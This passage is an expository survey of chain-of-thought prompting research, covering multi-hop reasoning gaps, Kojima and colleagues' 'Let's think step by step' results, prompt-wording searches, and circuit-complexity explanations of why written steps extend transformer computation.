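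Increasing model size helped more in later measurements. Besides the improvement in Llama 3 models, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found that the gap fell from 74% to 49% as OLMo 2 models grew from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In both families, each increase in size helped less than the one before. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, and DeepSeek-V3 had one of 41%. The different trend could be partly due to changes in method. The newer study used a wider set of tasks and put ten solved examples before each question, while the 2022 study used full-sentence questions.

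The gap also depended on what the model had to combine. One task was to find the opposite of a word and translate it into Spanish, going from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico". Another was to give the birth year of a book's author. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed 20% to 100% of the combined questions whose parts it could answer, depending on the task. Its accuracy on the parts of a task did not predict how often it could combine them.

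Models may answer some two-step questions correctly without taking both steps. The same study looked for traces of the intermediate result inside the model's layers. It usually found the untranslated opposite when the model correctly translated a word's opposite, but it usually didn't find the director when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. The method could have missed the director, or the model may have learned a direct association between the film and the year. If the model did learn such an association, the compositionality gap understates how often models fail when they have to chain two facts.

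### Combining remembered facts

Testing with invented facts rules out remembered associations, because a model can't have seen the facts combined before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two of these facts. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real, so the failure with two invented facts may come more from how a model stores newly taught facts than from a general inability to take two steps.

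In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) returned to real facts but combined them in unlikely ways. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A model probably hasn't memorized a link between Tesla and radon. Greenblatt also designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

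GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance at four hops. Newer models were much better at combining remembered facts, but their accuracy still fell steeply, only about one hop later than that of older models.

The prompts contained solved examples, so these are not zero-shot results. For the two higher pairs of scores, from Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the question was also followed by filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler contains no reasoning, but it gives the model more tokens to calculate over before it has to answer. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could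 still have gone unreported, and Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at slightly under 10%.

As in the Wikidata test, having the facts in the prompt made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 received tables of all the possible facts for each hop, and the prompt repeated the question and the tables several times. It then answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It got 99.7% of the single facts right from memory, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why it did much worse on multi-hop questions without the tables. With tables, though, each hop only requires finding matching text, which may be easier than recalling a fact.

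Greenblatt found that some models also did better with more familiar facts. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly. Models were somewhat better at recalling several numbers and adding them than at chaining the same number of lookups. Unlike the addition task, a chain requires the model to know one fact before it can tell which fact to look up next.

### How late the ability appears in training

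Newly trained models can fail at two hops even when the prompt contains the facts they need. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gives birth years for three people, such as 1987 for Ann. It then matches three more people to the first three by birth year, so that Bob, for example, shares Ann's. The model should complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987.

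Guessing among three years gives 33.3% accuracy, and almost every model scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter models built as Transformers, the standard design for language models, did clearly better, at about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements. Yet every model scored at least 99.1% when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, in a list of five, so the difficulty came from the second hop.

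The models had only initial training on general text, with no later training to follow instructions or reason. The far larger finished models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered all the two-hop chains in the prompt correctly, so models do eventually gain this ability. Size, more text and later training could each explain the difference, and the two studies can't separate their effects. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training. Finding out when a third hop becomes possible would be expensive, because each 8-billion-parameter run costs about $100,000.

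### Swaps and sums

Problems in which something changes repeatedly are closer to the coin story. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) tested models on stories about three people who each hold an apple, a banana or nothing, and who swap what they hold up to ten times. After seeing one solved example, the model had to say what one person ended up with. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, scored 100% with no swaps or one swap, 58% with two and 38% with three. GPT-3.5 scored 100% with no swaps, 62% with one, 45% with two and 25% with three. There were only 50 stories at each length, so individual scores could easily be off by ten points, but both models were clearly close to the level of guessing by the third swap.

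GPT-4o did much better on a related task, where three people in a line swapped places and the question was who stood to the left or right of whom. Without an instruction to reason, it scored between 96% and 100% for every number of swaps from one to ten. This is hard to reconcile with its results on the star-shaped networks, where it did no better than guessing once each arm had five points. Keeping track of three people's order may be much easier. GPT-4o may also have written out the swaps anyway, since Rezaee and colleagues used a program to extract the final answer from its replies, and extra text would not necessarily have counted against it.

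Models also do poorly at arithmetic when they answer directly, but recent results seldom separate problems by their number of steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without a chain of thought. The model solved 23.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several operations, and 16.8% of those in MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored 74.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 90.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The comparison is a little unfair because guessing earns about 25% on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice, but almost nothing on word problems.

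The steps in long addition can be counted, because each extra digit adds a column and possibly a carry. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on 100 sums of each length from 1 to 100 digits, using the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer". As the numbers grew, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models were already making errors at 20 digits. The prompt asked for only the answer, but some of the models, including GPT-5, can reason before their visible reply, so their scores may overstate what they can do without reasoning.

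A long sum also differs from a yes-or-no question because its answer takes several tokens, and the model runs a new forward pass for each one. The extra passes help less than they might, because the model writes the leftmost digits first, while carries start from the right. In 4,999,999 + 1, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that passes through all the other columns, so the model must work out that carry before it writes anything.

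## The instruction to think step by step

A model that can write before it answers can work through the carries in 4,999,999 + 1 from the right before it gives the first digit of the total. Wei and colleagues got models to write out their working by showing them worked examples, which someone had to write for each kind of problem. Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with a single sentence, which they used for every task they tested, including arithmetic, coin flips and dates.

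### Two calls for one problem

As with the coin problems, the method runs the model twice. In one arithmetic problem, Megan gets 11 pieces of Halloween candy from neighbors and 5 from her sister, and the question is how long the candy will last if she eats 8 pieces a day. Her 16 pieces will last 2 days. When text-davinci-002 had to give the number immediately, it answered 3 days. It gave the same answer after eight solved examples that showed only final answers.

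The prompt for the first call consists of the question, a marker that opens the answer, and "Let's think step by step." The sentence comes after the marker, so it begins the answer, and the model continues from there. For Megan's problem, the model wrote that she has 16 pieces and would eat 8 on the first day and 8 on the second.

For the second call, a program appends this reasoning to the first prompt, adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and runs the model again. In this example, the model wrote "2". The program keeps the first number in this second output. For a multiple-choice question, the program instead adds "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" and keeps the first capital letter. The added words depend on the format of the answer but not on the subject of the question.

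The model can also do some of the reasoning in the second call. Kojima and colleagues limited most replies to 128 tokens, which cut some of them short. With a different opening sentence, the model used up its tokens on Megan's problem before dividing 16 by 8, but still answered "2 days" in the second call. In another problem, Wendy sells all but 3 of 9 chocolate bars at $3 each. The model used up its tokens introducing a variable *x*, then answered $12 instead of $18 in the second call.

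The experiment covered 12 datasets and 17 models, with 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters where the size was known. It used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so running the same problem again should give the same text. The score still depends on which problems are in the test. With 600 problems, a score near 79% has a margin of error of about three points either way.

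### Problems with one step and problems with several

The table gives the percentage of problems that text-davinci-002 solved in six of the datasets. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model. In the last-letter task, the model must join the last letters of four names, so "Vinny Landon Miguel Caitlyn" gives "ynln".

| Dataset | Number of problems | Average words per problem | Direct answering | With the instruction |
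|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 508 | 27.4 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| AddSub | 395 | 31.5 | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 31.8 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| MultiArith | 600 | 31.8 | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 46.9 | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Last letters (four names) | 500 | 15.0 | 0.2 | 57.6 |

Kojima and colleagues classify the problems in SingleEq and AddSub as needing no multi-step calculation, and the instruction made little difference to the model's scores on either set. It roughly quadrupled the scores on MultiArith and GSM8K, whose problems take several operations. The model scored 57 points lower on MultiArith than on SingleEq without the instruction, but did as well on both with it.

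This suggests that writing out the steps helps when a later step needs the result of an earlier one. A one-step problem has no intermediate result to write down. The instruction reduced failures by about 13% on SingleEq, compared with 74% on MultiArith. A lack of room for improvement does not explain this difference, since the model failed a quarter of the SingleEq problems when it answered directly. Problem length does not explain it either, since AddSub and MultiArith problems are almost equally long.

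Still, comparing datasets gives weaker evidence than lengthening one kind of problem, because datasets differ in more than the number of steps. AddSub uses only addition and subtraction, while MultiArith also has multiplication and division. GSM8K has more varied wording. The split into one-step and multi-step datasets is also rough. One SingleEq problem adds up the three legs of a spaceship's journey, and *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes SingleEq as a set of problems with multiple operations.

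SVAMP also fits the pattern poorly. Kojima and colleagues count it among the multi-step sets, but its score rose by only three points. One of its problems asks how many green peaches are in 7 baskets that each hold 10 red and 2 green ones. Solving it requires ignoring the red peaches and doing a single multiplication, so SVAMP may contain fewer multi-step problems than the "multi-step" label suggests.

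In the last-letter task, the four look-ups do not form a chain, because finding the last letter of "Miguel" does not require the last letter of "Landon". The large gain on this task suggests that writing out the steps also helps a model collect several independent results before combining them. A curve of accuracy against number of steps for the coin or last-letter task would have been more informative, because adding names changes little except the length. But every problem in these two sets has exactly four names, so the experiment gives only one point on each curve.

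### How scoring changed the size of the gain

On the coin problems, the instruction raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. Much of this apparent gain comes from how Kojima and colleagues asked for the direct answer. The prompt that scored 12.8% ended with "The answer (Yes or No) is". When they shortened this to "The answer is", direct answering scored 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the shorter ending, the instruction raised accuracy to 87.8%, a gain of 34 points instead of 79.

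A score of 12.8% is well below what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions, so losing track of the coin can't be the only cause. Either the model tended to give the wrong answer, or many of its replies contained no "yes" or "no" that the program could read. The second explanation seems more likely, because the same change of ending raised the direct score from 12.7% to 54.3% on StrategyQA, another set of yes-or-no questions. The 34-point gain is therefore the better estimate of how much writing out the coin's position helped.

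The main arithmetic results are much more reliable. With the shorter ending, the instruction raised accuracy from 22.7% to 79.3% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 40.5% on GSM8K. The small differences on the easier sets are less reliable. Accuracy on SingleEq was 78.7% both with and without the instruction, so the earlier gain of three points disappeared.

Tracking Shuffled Objects, in which three people repeatedly swap balls or dance partners, gives a clearer result than the coin task. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. When answering directly, the model scored 31.3% with one ending and 29.7% with the other. With the instruction, it scored 52.4% and 52.9%. The model could follow some of the swaps, but apparently only when it wrote out its steps.

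### Models that gained nothing

Small models got little or no benefit from the instruction. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 1.5% of MultiArith directly and 2.3% with the instruction. The 175-billion-parameter version went from 3.3% to 19.0%. Five models from other developers, with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, all stayed between 1% and 4%.

An instruction to write steps is useful only if the model can usually get the individual steps right. When told to think step by step, GPT-2 repeated one sentence about Todd eating 32 cupcakes until it ran out of tokens. GPT-J wrote the labels "Step 1" to "Step 25" with nothing after them. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 did write steps for a problem in which Adam bought 2 boxes of chocolates and 5 boxes of caramels, with 4 pieces in each box, but it multiplied 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 and got 41 pieces instead of 28.

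The instruction helped larger PaLM models much more than smaller ones. On GSM8K, it added 0.3 percentage points at 8 billion parameters, 3.5 at 62 billion and 30.5 at 540 billion. Training also seemed to matter. When told to think step by step, text-davinci-001 solved 47.8% of MultiArith problems and text-davinci-002 solved 78.7%. Both models had been trained to follow instructions, but on different data. OpenAI had not published their sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, but it makes it hard to argue that the instruction simply starts to work above a certain number of parameters.

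### When another step spoils the answer

Kojima and colleagues read 50 of text-davinci-002's wrong replies to MultiArith. In five of them, the model had taken one unnecessary step. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at $9 each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The model correctly found that he had used 9 tickets and spent $81 on the ride, but then subtracted this from the $117 he had paid for all the tickets and answered $36.

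In another problem, eight children eat free at a restaurant while seven adults pay $5 each. The model correctly calculated the total as $35, but then added the eight children to get $43. The instruction tells a model to proceed in steps but does not specify when to stop. Worked examples show where a solution ends, which may be why only one of the 42 wrong replies that Kojima and colleagues read from the few-shot version had this fault. Unnecessary steps were still a minor cause of failure, and the largest group of errors was more complicated logical mistakes.

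On GSM8K, telling PaLM with 540 billion parameters to think step by step turned 35.3% of the problems from wrong to right and 4.8% from right to wrong. PaLM solved 7.7% of the problems both with and without the instruction, and failed 52.1% in both cases. The net gain was 30.5 points, but PaLM missed 38% of the few problems it had solved without the instruction.

One of these lost problems was about Marissa, who has walked 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles an hour overall. She has one hour left for 6 miles, so she must walk at 6 miles an hour, which was PaLM's direct answer. In its written solution, PaLM assumed she would walk the rest at 4 miles an hour, worked out that this takes 1.5 hours, and divided 6 by 1.5 to get 4 again. PaLM also lost some problems because the added sentence caused it to produce nothing but line breaks.

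Kojima and colleagues also found no gain on commonsense questions, where the difficulty is often knowing or judging something rather than chaining steps.

### How much the wording matters

Kojima and colleagues tested whether the exact wording mattered by trying 16 opening phrases on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. "Let's think step by step." scored highest, at 78.7%. The single word "First," scored 77.3%, a difference of about eight problems in 600. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" scored 72.2%. Reynolds and McDonell had suggested that phrase in 2021 but had not measured its effect across datasets.

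"Let's think" alone scored only 57.5%. In the problem about Megan's candy, the model continued the phrase with "about this in terms of days" and concluded that the candy would last 16 days. "Let's think step by step" makes such a continuation less likely, because a step naturally follows those words. That would also explain why "First," succeeded, though it contains no request to think.

Irrelevant openings did not help. The model scored 17.5% with a remark about a good restaurant nearby and 13.1% with "It's a beautiful day", compared with 17.7% for direct answering, so adding text before the answer was not enough by itself to raise accuracy. With "Don't think. Just feel.", it scored 18.8%. With "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer", it scored 18.7%. On Megan's problem, that instruction led the model to write steps, call its result incorrect and replace it with another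 wrong number.

Even some of these low scores include answers that were correct by luck. After the restaurant remark, the model wrote that Megan's candy would last 2.2 days. The second call turned this into "2", which counted as correct.

#### Asking for a plan

Later researchers tried to improve the instruction by addressing particular errors. Wang and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, the successor to text-davinci-002, 100 problems from GSM8K with the original instruction. The model got 46 wrong. They attributed 27 of these errors to misunderstanding the problem, 12 to missing steps and 7 to calculation.

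To reduce the missing steps, they wrote a new instruction that began "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan" and went on to ask the model to follow its plan step by step. A longer version also told the model to extract the relevant numbers, calculate intermediate results and pay attention to the arithmetic. On the same 100 problems, the longer version reduced missing-step errors from 12 to 7 and calculation errors from 7 to 5. Misunderstandings stayed at 27, as one might expect, since planning doesn't help if the model has misread the problem.

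On all of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 58.2% with the short plan and to 59.3% with the longer instruction. Accuracy rose more on MultiArith, from 83.8% to 91.8%, and on the coin task it went from 96.8% to 99.6%. But one more detailed instruction, which said to extract the numbers first and then solve the problem step by step but didn't ask for a plan, lowered the GSM8K score to 50.5%.

The gains from planning are probably somewhat overstated. Wang and colleagues tried several nearly identical versions of the long instruction on each dataset and used the best result in their main comparison. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, three such versions scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and they reported the 46.0%. Because they chose the wording using the same problems on which they measured its accuracy, some of its advantage may be due to chance.

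#### Letting a program search for the words

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes Automatic Prompt Engineer, a method that uses a computer to search for instructions. To improve on "Let's think step by step," the researchers collected solutions that text-davinci-002 had written after that sentence and discarded those with wrong answers. They then searched for an opening, starting with "Let's", that made the remaining solutions as probable as possible. The best one began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and ended with a phrase about being sure of the right answer. With it, the model solved 82.0% of MultiArith and 43.0% of GSM8K, about three and two points more, respectively, than with the original sentence.

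In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) let a language model propose the wordings. Their method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), shows the model earlier instructions with their scores and a few sample problems, then asks for a new instruction that will score higher. A program tests each new instruction on about 260 training problems from GSM8K, adds it and its score to the earlier ones, and repeats the process.

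The table shows accuracy on the separate GSM8K test problems for two Google models of the time. PaLM 2-L had only its initial training on text, while text-bison had also learned to follow instructions. For PaLM 2-L, the instruction came at the start of the answer, as in the 2022 method. For text-bison, it came before the question, except in the last row, where it came after.

| Wording | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
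|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way …" | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Best wording found by OPRO | 80.2 | 68.5 |

The best wording for PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." A wording without the advice about breathing, "Break this down.", scored almost the same, at 79.9%. However, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored only 49.4%. The two wordings that contain "step by step" therefore differed by 31 points on the same model and problems, and no difference in meaning would explain the gap.

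The ranking also changed between models. The sentence from Automatic Prompt Engineer had beaten the original on text-davinci-002, but it scored 13 points lower than the original on PaLM 2-L and about a point higher on text-bison. A study that tests one wording on one model may therefore give a poor estimate of what step-by-step instructions can do in general.

The wording mattered less for text-bison, whose scores in the table span 12 points, compared with 46 for PaLM 2-L. Because text-bison was trained to follow instructions, it may write out some working whatever the prompt says, which would also explain its higher score with no instruction.

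These instructions, found by search, are "zero-shot" only in a loose sense. The model sees no solved examples when it answers, but the search used problems with known answers to choose the wording. This makes the comparison with "Let's think step by step." a little uneven, because nobody had tuned that instruction for PaLM 2-L.

#### Asking for more steps

*The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended the instruction to "Let's think step by step, you must think more steps". With the longer instruction, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, rose from 64.1% to 76.1% on GSM8K, from 91.5% to 95.2% on MultiArith, and from 93% to 97% on the coin task. It rose by 14 points on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions.

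Scores on SingleEq, SVAMP and the last-letter task did not change. That fits the idea that longer reasoning helps mainly on problems with more steps, although the last-letter score of 69% left plenty of room to improve. The SingleEq and SVAMP averages were identical to two decimal places with both instructions, which is surprising for averages of three random runs. Jin and colleagues don't report how many steps the model wrote with each zero-shot instruction, so the better scores do not establish that it wrote more steps.

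In a few-shot test, they controlled the length of the reasoning more directly by changing the worked examples. They added steps that contained no new information, such as repeating the question, restating the current position of the coin, or checking the answer. With one set of examples, GSM8K accuracy rose from 65.8% to 78.8%. When they shortened the reasoning by merging sentences in the examples, accuracy fell to roughly the zero-shot level.

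Jin and colleagues conclude that the length of the reasoning matters more than its correctness, partly because putting a wrong number into an arithmetic example did little harm. Their coin results fit this less well, since an error in one example often disrupted the whole chain. The added steps could also improve accuracy for reasons other than length. Checking an answer can catch a mistake, and restating the coin's position puts the latest result close to where the model uses it.

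### Instructions compared with solved examples

In 2022, good worked examples still beat the instruction. The table gives text-davinci-002's scores as Kojima and colleagues measured them.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples showing only answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| The instruction alone | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Two worked examples | 84.8 | 41.3 |
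| Eight worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight worked examples, each opening with the instruction | 92.8 | 51.5 |

Most of the improvement came from getting the model to write out its reasoning, whether through the instruction or through worked examples. The instruction alone led to far higher accuracy than eight examples without reasoning, and on GSM8K it nearly matched two worked examples. With eight worked examples, accuracy was 8 points higher than with the instruction on GSM8K and 14 points higher on MultiArith.

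The worked examples had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues tested the model on MultiArith after giving it worked examples of common-sense questions, it scored 27.0%, compared with 78.7% with the instruction and no examples. Anyone using worked examples therefore has to know in advance what kind of problem the model will be given.

Worked examples may help partly by making a single chain of thought more reliable. PaLM scored 43.0% on GSM8K with the instruction and 56.9% with worked examples. When researchers had it write 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, the scores rose to 70.1% and 74.4%, so the gap shrank from 14 points to 4.

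By 2024, the choice between giving examples and giving only the instruction had become less important. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that adding examples largely did not change which datasets benefited from a chain of thought, and that the gains over direct answering were about as large with examples as without them.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that worked examples no longer helped strong models in mathematics. They tested open models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and some prompts also included worked examples, usually eight.

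When Cheng and colleagues corrected an error in the common scoring software, the instruction alone did as well as the instruction with examples, or better, in most tests. The software took the last number in a reply as the answer, but models without examples often put their answer in the box, as instructed, and the software misread it. The examples had seemed to help because they taught the models to finish in a form the software could read.

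The advantage that examples had in 2022 was probably real rather than a result of faulty scoring. Kojima and colleagues used a separate call to obtain the answer, and rewording that call changed the GSM8K score with the step-by-step instruction by only 0.2 points. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, weak and old models, including Llama 2 7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, still gained from examples. The advantage more plausibly disappeared because newer models have seen so many written solutions in training that eight more in the prompt teach them nothing.

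Better examples made little difference. Cheng and colleagues tried using as examples solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and by Qwen2.5-Max, a larger model than any they tested. These worked somewhat better than the traditional examples but seldom better than no examples. For Qwen2.5-72B, even replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" did not noticeably lower accuracy.

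They conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. One of their results suggests that this is overstated, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, it missed 183 problems without examples and 182 with them, but only 91 of these were the same, so the examples changed which problems the model got wrong.

The study shows that such models can do without examples, but it does not show whether they still need a step-by-step instruction, because every prompt contained one.

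In the same error counts, an open model with 8 billion parameters missed 183 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, a score of 86%, compared with 40.7% for text-davinci-002. Leading models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, so it can no longer distinguish between them or show much about the effect of a new instruction. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model described earlier still failed most of these problems when it answered directly, without a chain of thought.

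## Why written steps let a model compute more

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt leaves the model's parameters and layers unchanged, so the higher accuracy has to come from the text that the model writes before its answer. The leading explanation is that a model answering at once can do only a limited number of operations in sequence, and that writing down an intermediate result lets it do more.

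### The coin in one pass and in several

In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets every token use information from the tokens before it. That information comes from the layer below, so a chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the last has to be carried out over successive layers.

Suppose Ana flips the coin, Ben leaves it alone, Carla flips it and Dan leaves it alone. If the model follows the coin from person to person, the first layer can work out that Ana turns it to tails. Ben's turn depends on that result, so the model can't work it out until the second layer. It can't work out Carla's turn until the third layer, or Dan's until the fourth. Gopher has 80 layers, so this method would fail by the 81st person at the latest, however simple each turn is.

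If the model writes "After Ana, tails", "tails" becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, where the first layer can read it. To write Ben's line, the model only has to combine "tails" with Ben's action. Carla's and Dan's lines take the same small amount of work, so a few layers could be enough for any number of people.

The model also keeps its internal results from earlier passes, but a result from layer 40 can only feed into layer 41 and above. If the model writes the result down, later passes can use it from the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an "effective depth" that grows with the length of the written solution.

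However, a model that answers at once can count the flips, as Wei and colleagues' worked example does, instead of going from person to person. Attention can gather all the flips in one layer, because it can average over many tokens, and later layers can work out whether the total is odd. This takes about as many layers for eighty people as for eight. So whether a longer problem needs more layers depends on whether it has such a shortcut.

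### The limit on answering at once

Researchers study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, and its size is the total number of gates. A threshold circuit can use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth is the same for every input length and their size grows no faster than some power of that length.

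Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that its internal numbers have at most about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, just enough to record a position in the text.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how such proofs work. A small circuit can do the job of each operation within a layer, and joining these circuits gives a single circuit for the whole network. The number of layers does not grow with the input, so neither does the circuit's depth. The circuit needs majority gates because attention averages over many tokens.

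Feng and colleagues applied the limit to two kinds of school mathematics, arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations. They used remainders after division by a prime number so that only a fixed set of numbers could occur. Their theorem for arithmetic assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which is unproved. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Under this assumption, for any number of layers *L* and any polynomial *Q*, there is a length *n* at which no transformer with *L* layers and width at most *Q*(*n*) can solve every expression. The same holds for the systems of equations.

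Feng and colleagues showed how to build a five-layer transformer that solves arithmetic expressions of any length by writing out its work. At each step it does one operation and copies the rest, so it would turn 2 × (3 + 1) − 5 into 2 × 4 − 5, then 8 − 5, then 3. Four layers are enough for the equations. In their experiments, small transformers trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on written solutions learned the tasks and did well on problems longer than those they had seen.

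### Flipping a coin and shuffling cups

For a coin, only the number of flips matters. When someone shuffles five cups, A to E, the order of the swaps matters too. Swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third gives B, C, A, D, E. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B, D, E. A solver therefore can't work out where the cups end up just by counting how often each swap occurs.

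Most complexity theorists believe that no constant-depth circuit can track five shuffled objects through arbitrarily many rearrangements, because David Barrington showed in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹. A TC⁰ circuit that solved it would yield one for every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this holds, because rearrangements of three or four objects break down into stages that a threshold circuit can handle by counting.

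Li and colleagues tested the contrast by training small transformers from scratch on each task. On rearrangements of five objects, accuracy without written steps was usually about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions. Networks that wrote out the arrangement after each step solved the task. When the task was to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7, shallow networks did well at moderate lengths without written steps, although written steps helped on longer inputs.

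Written solutions give a network more to learn from in training, but feeding the intermediate results back into the network also made a difference. Li and colleagues tested this by training other networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without using those predictions as input. These networks did better than the ones trained on answers alone, but they still could not solve the five-object task well.

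Even the coin problem is easy only if the network's numbers become more precise as the story gets longer. Among 1,000 people, going from 500 to 501 flips changes the average by only a thousandth, which a number with too few bits can't record. Li and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of bits, a transformer answering at once can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits can't tell odd from even for inputs of every length. So at fixed precision, no fixed number of layers is enough for coin stories of every length, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

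### How much writing is enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it is allowed to write. The table combines their results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta report.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
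|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| Up to some power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length. It includes solving linear equations and finding a route through a network. The coin and the five cups belong in the third row, since a coin has two possible states and five cups have 120 possible orders.

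Writing only log *n* tokens adds nothing in this classification because a circuit can check every possible text in parallel and select the one that the transformer would have written. If each token is either 0 or 1, ten tokens can form 1,024 different texts, and log₂ *n* tokens can form only *n*.

The lower rows follow from a more general result. Let TIME(*t*(*n*)) be the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps, and let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be those that a transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens first. For *t*(*n*) of at least *n*, and leaving out logarithmic factors on the right,

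TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²)

The left side means that a transformer can carry out one step of the machine with each token it writes. The written text serves as the machine's memory. To read a memory cell, the transformer uses the recorded movements to find the machine's last visit to that cell, then looks up what the machine wrote there. This construction requires a transformer with an idealized form of attention and a small change to how each layer rescales its input.

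Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. In their proof, each token the transformer writes is the output of one gate. To evaluate "B and not A", the transformer first writes the value of "not A". In the next pass, it looks up that value and B, then writes the output of the AND gate. A circuit with *T* gates therefore takes about *T* written tokens, however deep it is.

### Why the theorems do not predict where a model fails

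The limits apply only to solutions that are always correct, and only as inputs keep growing. Merrill and Sabharwal point out in their 2022 paper that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. The positive results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length.

A model that answers at once could track shuffled cups by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining those results in pairs, and so on, instead of following one swap at a time. Eight swaps take three rounds, and a thousand take ten. A model with 80 layers that used four layers per round could complete 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. A fixed number of layers does limit how many swaps a model can track, but that limit can be far beyond the length of any test described here.

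Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, yet its accuracy was close to chance after three swaps among three people. Tracking three objects is in TC⁰, so the theorems don't rule out a transformer that does it perfectly in one pass. The failure must have had other causes, most likely how the model had learned to use its layers.

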